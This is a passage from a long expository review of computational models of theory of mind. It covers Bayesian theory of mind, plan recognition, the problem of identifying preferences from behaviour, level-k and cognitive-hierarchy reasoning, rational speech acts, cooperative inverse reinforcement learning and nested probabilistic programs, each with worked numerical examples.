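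| Prefers oranges, expects one | 7 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Prefers oranges, doubts there is one | −1 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Prefers apples, expects an orange | 1.6 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Prefers apples, doubts there is an orange | −1.6 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.32 |

If the person walks to the box, the observer can infer both what they want and what they believe, because only one combination of desire and belief makes the walk worthwhile. The strength of this inference depends on β. At β = 0.1, the observer would give that combination a probability of only 0.38 after seeing the same walk.

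If the person takes the apples, three explanations remain almost equally good. The person may prefer apples and expect an orange in the box, prefer apples and doubt that there is one, or prefer oranges and doubt that there is one. After seeing this choice, learning about the person's belief or desire changes what the observer should think about the other. The observer assigns a probability of 0.38 that the person expected an orange. If a friend mentions that the person prefers oranges, this falls to 0.16, because someone who wanted an orange and expected one would probably have gone to the box. If the friend says the person prefers apples, it rises to 0.50. An observer who kept only separate probabilities for desire and belief could not make these adjustments.

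The observer can also learn about the world from the person's actions. Suppose the box has a glass side that only the person can see through, and the observer initially thinks the box is equally likely to hold an orange or be empty. If the person looks in and then walks to the box, the observer's probability that it holds an orange rises to 0.95.

### The food-truck experiments

Baker and colleagues tested BToM on 73 scenes like the one with the student. Sixteen people rated how much he liked each of the three trucks and what he had originally believed was in the far parking spot. The scenes varied the position of the building, his starting point, his path, and whether a truck was in the far spot.

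The experimenters also tested two "lesioned" versions of the model, one in which the student already knows where every truck is and one in which walking carries no penalty. A fourth model, the motion heuristic, predicted the ratings directly from which truck the student moved towards, without representing mental states.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
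| Student knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Both lesioned models failed completely on beliefs. In one, the student knows where every truck is, so he can't hope to find one that hasn't come. In the other, walking takes no effort, so he might as well check the far spot whatever he expects to find, and his going there reveals little about his expectations.

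The motion heuristic is a stronger alternative to BToM. It predicted the belief ratings as well as BToM did, although it used five weights fitted to those ratings and its predictions fell mostly into two clusters. The belief ratings alone therefore don't show that people reason with a theory of mind. BToM's advantage is that it predicted both kinds of rating with one model.

The figure of 0.91 for desires mostly reflects differences between seven broad types of scene, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and comes back". BToM predicted those differences well. Within a type, its predictions had almost no relation to people's ratings of desire, but those ratings hardly varied, so there was little to predict. The experimenters also left out five scenes that didn't fit a rational agent, so the results provide little evidence about how people interpret behaviour that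 looks irrational.

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which 176 people inferred the locations of three food carts they could not see from the path of someone who liked cart A best, then B, then C. Carts A and B might be closed. In one scene, the person looks at the north spot, goes to look at the west spot, and returns to the north one to eat. Cart A can't be open in the north, or the search would have ended there. It can't be in the east either, because someone who hadn't yet found it would have kept looking. So A is in the west but closed, B is in the north and C is in the east. People and BToM both overwhelmingly favored this arrangement.

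This is better evidence for BToM than the first experiment, because nobody had designed the model for the task. Even with 48 newly fitted weights, the heuristic reached only 0.61.

BToM describes which conclusions people reach, but not the steps they take to reach them. Baker and colleagues suggest that people might guess an agent's desires first, use them to infer the agent's beliefs, and then alternate between the two, instead of considering every combination at once. They tested only adults, so it is also an open question when children become able to make these inferences.

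### Plan recognition

Computer scientists have worked on a similar problem, called plan recognition, in which a system has to work out what a user or another program is trying to do. Older systems mostly compared the observed actions with a library of known plans. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner. In this method, a goal explains the observed actions if an optimal plan for that goal includes them, so a single wasted step can rule out the agent's true goal.

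Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), removed this weakness. For each possible goal G, an ordinary planner finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, and the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The probability of the observations is then:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (cost with O − cost without O)))

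In one example, an agent wanders across a grid where straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost √2. After six steps, its path no longer fits an optimal plan for any of the six possible goals. Reaching goal A would cost 11.2 with the observed steps and 8.1 without them, a difference of 3.2. For goal C, the difference is only 0.8. If β is 1 and the two goals were equally likely beforehand, C is about seven and a half times as likely as A.

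Comparing the two plans also identifies goals that make an action necessary. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally starts by going up, and one goal is straight above it while another is above and to the left. The first move is on a shortest route to both goals. But avoiding that move would add two steps to the route to the first goal and none to the route to the second, so the first goal becomes more likely.

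The formula is an approximation because it uses only the best plan that includes the observed action and the best plan that doesn't. If there are four equally good plans and only one includes the action, the action should have a probability of 1/4, but the formula gives 1/2.

In one test, an agent was stacking six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, and a program had to infer the word from half of the agent's moves. With an optimal planner, the program always ranked the true word first or tied for first, but each problem took nearly 24 minutes on average. A planner that returned the best plan it could find within a time limit was equally accurate and took four minutes. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds and succeeded 54% of the time, though it did much better in most of the other domains.

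This method assumes that the agent and the observer both know the initial state, so it can't represent a false belief. Ramírez and Geffner (2011), in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, extended the approach to agents with incomplete information. In their example, a man is looking for item A, item B or both. A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 2 with probability 0.4, while B is most likely to be in drawer 2 and has only a 0.1 chance of being in drawer 1. He overlooks an item in an open drawer 20% of the time. The observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. This raises the probability that he wants only A from 0.4 to 0.53, since he may well have started with the most likely place for A and gone back in case he had missed it.

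The observer in this example may miss some of the searcher's actions and doesn't see what he finds. To estimate how likely the observed actions are, the program simulates many complete searches for each goal and counts how many contain those actions in the same order.

The mathematics is close to BToM's, but the observer already knows the man's initial beliefs and infers only his goal, whereas BToM infers both. Plan recognisers are also judged on whether they find the agent's actual goal, while the food-truck experiments measured whether BToM agreed with human observers, who might all have been wrong about a real student.

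Later researchers have extended the planning approach to agents that behave irrationally. In *Planning as Goal Recognition*, Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026) use the approach to improve planning. Their planner treats each partial plan as another agent's behaviour, estimates how likely that agent is to be pursuing the goal, and explores the most promising plans first.

### Inferring relationships

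An agent's goals can concern other people. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) use inverse planning to infer whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) study what two people's joint actions reveal about their relationship. If Alice and Bob take bites from the same burrito, most people would guess that they are close friends or a couple.

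The model treats a relationship as something like an obstacle in a maze, because it makes some actions more costly than others. The cost of an action is the physical effort it takes plus the discomfort it causes:

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk measures how much the action exposes people to each other, intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort.

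Suppose the burrito is worth 6 to the pair, biting from the same one has a risk of 5, and leaving without it is worth 0. They could also fetch a knife, which removes the risk. An observer thinks their intimacy is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9. With γ = 1, the discomfort of biting is 4 if their intimacy is 0.2 and 0.5 if it is 0.9. If the knife is close by and fetching it takes 1 unit of effort, seeing them bite from the same burrito raises the probability of an intimacy of 0.9 to 0.93 (at β = 1). If fetching the knife takes 4 units, the probability rises only to 0.67, because even acquaintances might then put up with the discomfort.

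In six experiments, 1,554 participants read short stories and made inferences like these. A language model generated other actions the pair could have taken and scored each option, and the inverse-planning model used these scores to predict people's judgements. Its predictions correlated with those judgements at about 0.99. This correlation compares averages over many stories, which removes much of the disagreement between individual readers.

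Comparisons with simpler models are more informative. A model that left out discomfort could not infer anything about the relationship. A model that included only discomfort correctly treated sharing a burrito as a sign of intimacy, but did not treat it as a weaker sign when people were very hungry or the knife was far away. The full model also worked for stories about sharing a sleeping bag or letting someone use an unlocked phone, even with weights estimated only from the food stories.

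The model treats the pair as a single agent with shared knowledge, so it can't represent a case where Alice reluctantly shares the burrito because Bob thinks they are closer than she does.

### When watching is worth the cost

Observers in these experiments only watch, but in ordinary life, watching takes time that people could spend finding things out for themselves. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied how people choose between watching others and exploring for themselves, using a game in which players had to reach a treasure chest. Coloured barriers blocked some chests, and only one of several wizards had the amulet needed to pass. On each turn, players could move, losing 3 points, or watch another character take a step, losing 1 point. They lost 5 points for asking a wizard for the amulet.

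The model compares the cost of acting now with the expected cost of watching first:

expected cost of watching = Σ pᵢ × (cost of watching under hypothesis i + cost of the player's own plan afterwards)

Each hypothesis i specifies what the other character wants and believes, and pᵢ is its probability, computed by inverse planning. The program updates these probabilities after every step using an algorithm called sequential inverse plan search.

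Suppose a player expects to lose 40 points by searching alone. If the other character also needs the amulet, six steps of watching will show which wizard has it, leaving a 25-point journey and a total loss of 31 points. If the character is going to an unblocked chest, four steps of watching will reveal this but nothing about the amulet, so the player must still search alone and loses 44 points in total. If the two possibilities are equally likely, watching has an expected loss of 37.5 points and is better than searching immediately. If the chance that the character needs the amulet is only one in four, the expected loss from watching is 40.75 points and the player should start searching.

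Across four experiments, the model's predictions of how long people would watch matched their behaviour closely, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95, even though the researchers had fixed all its parameters in advance. A version that inferred goals but left out the cost of watching tended to predict watching for too long. Another version included the cost but not the character's goals, so it could not predict when watching would be useful.

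In the last experiment, one character (the expert) knew where the amulet was and the other (the novice) did not. People watched the novice instead of the expert when there were only a few wizards and the novice was standing next to one, because what the novice did next would show whether that wizard had the amulet. In all four experiments, people watched more than the model predicted. They may have been curious, or unsure of their own understanding of the characters.

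### The identifiability objection

All these models assume that the agent plans reasonably well. The main objection to inverse planning is that an observer can't confirm this assumption from behaviour, and can't infer what the agent wants without it.

A milder problem arises even if the observer knows exactly how the agent plans. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and change the rewards as follows, where γ is now the discount factor:

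r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

Over a whole journey, these adjustments cancel except for a part that depends only on the starting point. They therefore change the value of every plan from that point by the same amount, so the agent behaves as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, in general, behaviour identifies rewards only up to an adjustment of this kind.

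More observation can solve this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that an observer can identify an agent's rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences. It also explains that behaviour alone can't identify both preferences and beliefs, but an observer who knows the preferences may be able to infer the beliefs. The friend's remark about oranges helped in this way.

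Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a problem that more observation does not solve. Their argument runs as follows:

1. At best, an observer can learn a person's entire policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation.
2. The policy comes from a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.
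3. For any reward function, there is a planner that would turn it into this policy. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.
4. So the policy alone does not rule out any reward function.
5. Choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward function does not help, because some absurd combinations are at least as simple as the sensible one.
6. Therefore the observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they plan that do not come from observing behaviour.

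Step 3 is trivially true once any planner is allowed, so the argument depends mostly on step 5. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the combination. Any combination that fits can be used to produce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Three absurd combinations are almost as simple as the policy, because a few extra lines of code can construct them from it. In one, the person wants nothing and acts out of habit. In another, the person wants only to do exactly what they do. In the third, the person wants to do anything except what they do, and always chooses the worst option by their own standards.

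A realistic combination would have to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details make the realistic combination longer than the absurd ones, but they present this as a conjecture, and which combination is longer depends on the programming language.

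Their stronger argument does not need the conjecture. They reverse the reward function in the sensible combination and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The new combination is barely longer and produces the same behaviour. With softmax choice, this changes the signs of β and of every utility, which leaves their product the same. Someone who hates oranges and tends to choose what they like least would therefore walk to the box with the same probability, 0.82, as someone who loves oranges and expects to find one.

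Both explanations make the same predictions in every situation, so an observer who only wants to predict the person doesn't need to choose between them. But someone who wants to help has to know which is right, because one explanation implies bringing the person an orange and the other implies taking it away.

This does not refute BToM as an account of how people interpret each other, because BToM models observers as assuming that others act rationally. But observers who share this assumption could all be wrong about the person they are watching. Baker and colleagues accept that observers may overestimate how rational others are, especially outside simple settings such as walking to get food.

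One reply to the objection is to assume a more realistic planner. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe, Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. This can prevent serious errors. Suppose someone prefers apples but walks to the box every day out of habit. An observer who assumes softmax choice and unchanging beliefs will be more than 99.9% sure after two days that this person prefers oranges, and further observations will increase that confidence. An observer whose model allows for habits could avoid this mistake. However, leaving "always chooses the worst option" off the list of possible biases is already an assumption of the kind that step 6 requires.

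The choice of planner also determines how much an observer can learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what they want. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average performance approaches that of the best strategy, they can infer the learner's favourite action in each state but not how the other actions rank. If the observer instead assumes softmax choice, they can estimate the whole reward function. But a perfect softmax chooser would have to know the exact value of every action, which is unrealistic for someone with limited time and knowledge.

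Another reply relies on prior knowledge of what people want. An observer who knows that people usually enjoy food can dismiss the idea that someone at a fruit stall is trying to get the worst fruit. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people must use such knowledge, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. They argue only that people could not have learned all of it by observing behaviour. This seems right, but it is less damaging to inverse planning than the title of their paper might suggest, because inverse planning can use assumptions from other sources, provided that the modeller states them and they are true.

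Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward function that fits the evidence and choosing the action with the best worst-case result across them. This works well if the remaining candidates are similar. If they include both a love of oranges and an equally strong hatred of them, bringing an orange could do as much harm as good, and the safest choice is to do nothing. To rule out one of these candidates, the helper would still need an assumption about how the person plans.

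## How many levels of reasoning are needed

The observer in the food-truck experiments models a student who is not thinking about anyone else. When the other agent is also modelling the observer, the modeller has to decide how many levels of reasoning to include. To study how many levels people reach, economists have used games in which each extra level leads to a different choice.

### Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

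In the best-known of these games, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Two thirds of the average can't be above 67, so nobody should pick a higher number. If everyone realises this, nobody should pick a number above 45, and each further step of reasoning lowers the limit again. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, but in experiments the average is typically between 20 and 35.

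Two models explain this result by assuming that players stop partway. In both, level-0 players pick at random, so their average is 50.

- In **level-k reasoning**, a level-k player assumes that everyone else is at level k − 1 and chooses the best response.
- In the **cognitive hierarchy** model, a level-k player assumes that the others are spread over all the levels from 0 to k − 1, and chooses the best response to that mixture.

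Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume that the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τᵏ / k!

The single parameter, τ, is the average level of reasoning. Each player knows the relative numbers of players at each lower level but doesn't account for others at their own level or above.

Suppose τ is 1.5, so that 22% of players are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at one of these two levels, with 40% at level 0 and 60% at level 1. They expect an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guess two thirds of that, 26.7.

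| Level | Share of players | Guess in level-k reasoning | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |

The models diverge at higher levels. A level-10 player guesses 0.9 in level-k reasoning and 22.3 in the cognitive hierarchy. The average guess of the cognitive-hierarchy population is 33.5, so 22.3 is the winning number. In the cognitive hierarchy, each additional level of reasoning makes a player's beliefs more accurate, though by less than the one before. In level-k reasoning, additional levels eventually make beliefs less accurate, because a level-10 player, for example, thinks everyone else is at level 9.

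A market-entry game helps distinguish the models. Firms decide simultaneously whether to enter a market. Entrants earn 1 if there is room for all of them and 0 if there isn't, while staying out earns 0.5. Suppose there is room for 30% of the firms and τ is again 1.5. Level-0 firms enter half the time, and level-1 firms expect this and stay out. In the cognitive hierarchy, level-2 firms expect only 20% of the others to enter, so they enter. Firms at higher levels expect the market to be too full and stay out. In total, 36% enter. If there is room for only 10%, level-2 firms also stay out, and 11% enter.

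In level-k reasoning, level-2 firms expect nobody to enter, so they enter however little room there is. Level-3 firms expect everyone to enter, so they stay out. With the same share of players at each level, 41% enter whether there is room for 10% or for 30%. In experiments, entry rises steadily with the available room, as the cognitive hierarchy model predicts. In that model, the total number of entrants is close to the equilibrium number even though few of the simulated firms reason beyond level 3.

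Fields number the levels differently. A player who chooses the best response to random behaviour is at level 1 in both of these models, but at level 0 in an I-POMDP, where even a level-0 agent plans and treats other agents as noise. Hoang and Low base their planner on the cognitive hierarchy but use the I-POMDP numbering, as do the two-player experiments and simulations described below.

### Estimates from experiments

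Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 60 matrix and market-entry games. The median was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 0.98 and 2.21. The model fitted all five sets of games better than Nash equilibrium did. Across 24 groups playing number-guessing games, the mean estimate was 1.61 and the median 1.30, with large differences between groups:

| Group | Average guess | Estimated τ |
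|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 |
| Readers who entered a newspaper contest | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| US high-school students | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| 80-year-olds | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 |

These figures reflect how well players understood the rules as well as their theory of mind. In the two-player game, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice whatever the other player does. Students at Pasadena City College nevertheless averaged 54, and students at Caltech averaged 22. The estimate of τ for the Pasadena students is 0, but a player who understood the rules would not have needed to model anyone.

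A low guess is also ambiguous. Someone who picks 22 may have reasoned through two levels and stopped, or may have worked out the equilibrium and then correctly predicted that most people wouldn't play it.

In three of the matrix games, the cognitive hierarchy model failed badly because many people chose the equilibrium strategy, which cannot be reached with any number of reasoning levels.

Some games need very few levels of reasoning. In a stag hunt, each player earns 1 if everyone cooperates, nothing if they cooperate and someone else doesn't, and a safe payoff of, say, 0.4 if they don't cooperate. With two players, a level-1 player in the cognitive hierarchy thinks the other will cooperate with probability 1/2. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.5, which is more than 0.4, so they cooperate. With three players, the chance that both others cooperate is 1/4, so the expected payoff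 falls to 0.25 and they choose the safe option. All higher levels make the same choice as level 1, because either choice is an equilibrium if everyone makes it. This fits experiments in which larger groups more often ended up in the worse equilibrium.

### Games against a single opponent

In 2002, the psychologists Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang studied depth of reasoning with a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or move on. Suppose Alice and Bob have a counter on square A. Alice can leave it there or move it to B. If she moves it, Bob can leave it on B or move it to C, and if he moves it, Alice chooses between C and D. Their chances of winning depend on where it ends up:

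| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's chance of winning | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bob's chance of winning | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A "myopic" Bob compares only B with C, so he moves to C. Alice can then move to D and have a 0.8 chance of winning, so she should leave A. A "predictive" Bob realises that she would move to D, so he stops at B. Alice would then have only a 0.4 chance, so she should stay at A. Her first choice therefore shows whether she expects a myopic Bob, which is level 1 reasoning, or a predictive Bob, which is level 2.

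In Hedden and Zhang's games, each player had separate payoffs from 1 to 4. People mostly began by treating the opponent as myopic, and those who faced a predictive opponent adjusted only gradually. Prashant Doshi, Adam Goodie and colleagues later replaced these payoffs with the players' chances of winning, which add up to 1, as in the table. This makes the game purely competitive and simpler, since one player's chance determines the other's. In this version, most participants expected a predictive opponent from the start.

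The same group also used longer games that could reveal level-3 reasoning. Qu, Doshi and Goodie (2012), in *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, fitted models based on I-POMDPs to the results. The participants thought they were playing a person, but the opponent was a program that was myopic, predictive or "super-predictive" (level 2). The models assume softmax choice and slow learning:

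new probability of a model of the opponent ∝ old probability × (likelihood of the observation)^γ

With γ = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and an observation that is four times as likely under one model as under another multiplies the odds between them by 4. For people facing the myopic opponent, the estimate of γ in the fullest model was 0.164, so the same observation multiplied the odds by only 1.26. They would need about six such observations to learn as much as a Bayesian learns from one.

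This model predicted how well people would play against the super-predictive opponent with a mean squared error of 0.0009, compared with 0.0082 for a model that only tracked how often the opponent had made each move and 0.45 for random choice. Against the myopic opponent, this model's error was 0.0014, while the move-tracking model's error of 0.0123 was higher than the 0.0041 for random choice.

The good fit shows that people's choices were consistent with level-3 reasoning. But a player can get the same answers by starting at the last square and working backwards, asking at each square what the player to move would do. This does not require holding a thought like "he thinks that I think that he thinks" in mind all at once.

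### What an extra level is worth

In a simulation, the researcher knows each agent's level of reasoning and can measure how much the agent gains from it. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013), agents played repeated competitive games against opponents one level below them.

In these simulations, a level-0 agent estimates the opponent's next move from past moves and chooses the best response. A level-1 agent also works out what it would do in the opponent's position, a level-2 agent allows for an opponent who does the same, and so on. An agent makes a prediction at each of its levels and tracks how confident it is in each level. It becomes more confident in a higher level only when that level predicted the opponent's move correctly and the lower levels did not. A level-3 agent can therefore play like a level-1 agent if that works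 better.

In rock-paper-scissors, level-1 agents usually beat level-0 agents, and level-2 agents did almost as well against level 1. Level-3 agents had only a small advantage over level 2. Level-4 agents had no advantage over level 3, and whichever agent learned faster tended to win.

The third level of reasoning added little in rock-paper-scissors. De Weerd and colleagues considered whether this was because the game has only three moves, but the third level also added little in a version with five. They found the same pattern in a bidding game in which each player has tokens worth 1 to 5 and uses each token once, so bidding high now leaves weaker tokens for later. Level 3 barely beat level 2, and level 4 gave no further advantage.

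All these agents work in much the same way, and each assumes that its opponent learns as fast as it does. The results therefore don't rule out that a third level would help against a very different opponent.

The value of each level of reasoning also depends on the game. *Higher-order theory of mind in negotiations under incomplete information* (2013) simulated agents trading in Colored Trails, a game in which players' interests partly overlap. The first level helped only a little, but the second helped greatly because it let agents reason about what their own offers revealed. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014) again found diminishing returns above the second level.

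### Speaking to be understood

Reasoning about another person's reasoning also helps people who share a goal. In 2012, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the rational speech act model. In this model, a speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and the listener interprets them by considering why the speaker chose them.

Suppose there are three faces. One is bare, one has glasses, and one has glasses and a hat. The speaker wants the listener to pick out one of them and can say only "glasses" or "hat". The model builds up from a listener who takes words literally:

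1. **Literal listener (level 0).** "Glasses" is true of two faces, so the listener gives each a probability of 1/2. "Hat" is true of only one face, which gets a probability of 1.
2. **Speaker (level 1).** The speaker's utility for a word is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener would give to the right face, minus any cost of saying the word. Words here are free and β is 1, so softmax choice makes the chance of choosing each word proportional to that probability. For the face with only glasses, the speaker has to say "glasses". For the face with both, the probabilities are 1/2 for "glasses" and 1 for "hat", so the speaker says "glasses" 1/3 of the time and "hat" 2/3 of the time.
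3. **Pragmatic listener (level 2).** On hearing "glasses", this listener compares how likely the speaker was to say it for each face, 1 and 1/3. If the faces were equally likely beforehand, the face with only glasses now has a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

The pragmatic listener's reasoning is that a speaker who meant the face with the hat would probably have said "hat".

Repeating steps 2 and 3 gives 0.83, and repeating them again gives 0.875. Most of the improvement comes from the first round. A listener who assigns 0.83 after hearing "glasses" may instead have reasoned for just one round but assumed a more careful speaker, since one round with β = 2 also gives 0.83. As in inverse planning, an observer can't always separate how deeply someone reasons from how reliably they choose.

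The starting point is less arbitrary here than in many games because speaker and listener both know what "glasses" literally means, whereas the players in a guessing game have no shared knowledge of what a level-0 player would do. The model also covers what listeners infer about a speaker's beliefs from an utterance. Pan and Bergen (2025), in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, found that it predicted people's inferences of this kind better than language models did.

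A listener who overestimates how carefully the speaker chooses words can be far too confident. Suppose the speaker picks any true word at random, but the listener assumes β = 10. On hearing "glasses", the listener is 99.9% sure that the face has no hat, when the correct probability is 2/3.

### Acting to be understood

People can also use actions to tell someone what they want. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. In ordinary inverse planning, the observer assumes the person would act the same way if nobody were watching. In the cooperative version, the person has a reason to choose actions that teach the robot about the reward, even when other actions would otherwise be better.

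Suppose a robot watches Alice take a piece of fruit and then buys her fruit for the week. It thinks she is equally likely to want only oranges or to like both apples and oranges. In either case she would slightly prefer an orange right now, but the two possibilities call for different shopping:

| | Value of a crate of oranges | Value of a mixed crate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants only oranges | 10 | 5 |
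| Alice likes both | 2 | 10 |

If Alice ignores the robot, she takes an orange either way, and the robot learns nothing. It should then buy the mixed crate, which is worth 7.5 on average, compared with 6 for the oranges. The best joint plan is for Alice to take an apple if she likes both. Her breakfast is slightly worse, but the robot learns which crate to buy, and that crate is worth 10 in either case.

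This plan works only if the robot is right about Alice's level:

- **The robot overestimates her.** Alice takes an orange without thinking about the robot, which concludes that she wants only oranges. It buys a crate of them, worth 6 on average and only 2 if she likes both.
- **The robot underestimates her.** Alice takes an orange to show that she wants only oranges, but the robot thinks she would have taken it anyway. It buys the mixed crate, which is worth 5 to her. If she likes both, the mixed crate is what she wants, so the average is 7.5.

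Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proved in 2019 that, in games with a shared reward, wrongly assuming that a person is not teaching is safer than wrongly assuming that they are. But a robot that always assumes the person is not teaching gives up the gains from teaching. In this example, the robot should treat an orange as a signal if it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that Alice is following the plan.

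### Why people stop early

People may reason only a few levels deep because they can't manage more, or because stopping there is sensible. Each extra level takes effort, and a player gains nothing by reasoning far beyond everyone else.

Some of the evidence suggests a limit on how many levels people can reason through. Estimates of τ tend to be higher for highly trained groups, and Camerer and colleagues mention unpublished results in which τ fell below 1 when players also had to infer things from each other's signals. They attribute this drop to updating beliefs, which uses up working memory. They also cite a study in which people with better working memory were modestly better at ruling out bad strategies step by step.

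But a fixed limit can't explain why the same kinds of people reason further in some conditions than in others. Raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per person per round roughly doubled τ in one guessing game. Asking players to predict what others would do sometimes made them reason further, as did Doshi and Goodie's simpler competitive games. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber compared individual players across games and found that their levels were fairly consistent within one family of similar games but almost unrelated within another. Direct measures of strategic intelligence generally did not predict a player's level.

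The test of strategic intelligence behind that last finding may not measure how many levels someone can reason through, which weakens the finding as evidence against a limit. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) raise this concern about separate ability tests in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* and propose a way to identify the limit without them.

Other people's shallow reasoning can't be the whole explanation either. If the average guess is 33.5, a player who expects this will guess about 22, however deeply they can reason. But if everyone could reason deeply and expected the same of everyone else, the average would not be 33.5. So some players must stop early for another reason, or people must underestimate each other. In the two-player guessing game, 0 is the best guess whatever the other player does, so a high guess is a mistake.

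Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi suggest in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition* that the main difficulty in repeated games comes before reasoning at deeper levels, when players have to start predicting their opponent. Players can learn by repeating whatever has worked, without forming beliefs about the opponent, and some may never switch to prediction. Such a player would look like a shallow reasoner even if they could follow several levels of reasoning in a story.

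The evidence best fits the view that people choose how many levels to reason, and that their ability affects how much effort deeper reasoning takes. If so, there is no single human level to build into a model. An agent that deals with people should consider several levels possible, expect most people to be at the lower ones, and revise its estimate when the stakes or the game change. Two levels of modelling are often enough, but the muddy children puzzle and the electronic mail game show that some problems depend on much higher orders of belief.

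## Computing with nested beliefs

To predict what Bob will do, Alice has to work through her own reasoning and Bob's, including any reasoning he does about her. For a computer to help, someone has to write this reasoning as a program and find a way to run it that keeps the calculation from growing too large.

### Inference inside a program

A probabilistic model is usually written as a Bayesian network, a graph with one node for each uncertain quantity and arrows from causes to effects. One network can represent Sally's belief, her desire and her action. But its set of nodes is fixed, and evidence entered at any node can change the probabilities at all the others. Evidence shouldn't spread this way between nested beliefs. When Anne works out what Sally would conclude from seeing the lid ajar, the probability Sally gives to the marble being in the box should rise to 0.4, but Anne's own belief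 about the marble should not change.

Let y be a fact that Anne is unsure about, z something that Sally infers, and D the evidence Sally sees. The two kinds of conditioning then give different distributions:

- conditioning the whole model: P(y | D) × P(z | y, D)
- conditioning only Sally: P(y) × P(z | y, D)

In the second case, Sally's probabilities have to add up to 1 separately for every value of y. Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, calls this problem "doubly intractable" because the total needed for rescaling is different for each y and often cannot be calculated exactly. Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025), in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, say the same rescaling step is why conditioning combines so badly with other operations.

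Nested conditioning is a Bayesian inference that contains another agent's Bayesian inference as one of its steps. Rainforth calls this "nested inference" and uses "nested conditioning" for an easier operation that existing software handles correctly.

A probabilistic program can express this directly. It is an ordinary program with some random steps, so each run produces one sample from a distribution. *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2008) presented a language of this kind based on Lisp. Its procedure "eval" runs a piece of program, and "query" runs it on the condition that something is true. For example, a query for two fair coin flips, given that at least one is heads, returns two heads a third of the time. Since "query" is a procedure like any other, a programmer can put one query inside another. *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs* (Stuhlmüller) describes the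 advance as letting conditioning happen inside a model, when before it could only be applied to the model from outside.

According to Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, the language can express every probability distribution that a computer can calculate. They also say that the general procedure for inference in these programs is often impractical.

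### Zoe looks for Ali

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced memo, a programming language designed for building models of nested beliefs, in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*. According to MIT, the project began at a lunch in June 2024 where researchers complained about how hard such models were to build.

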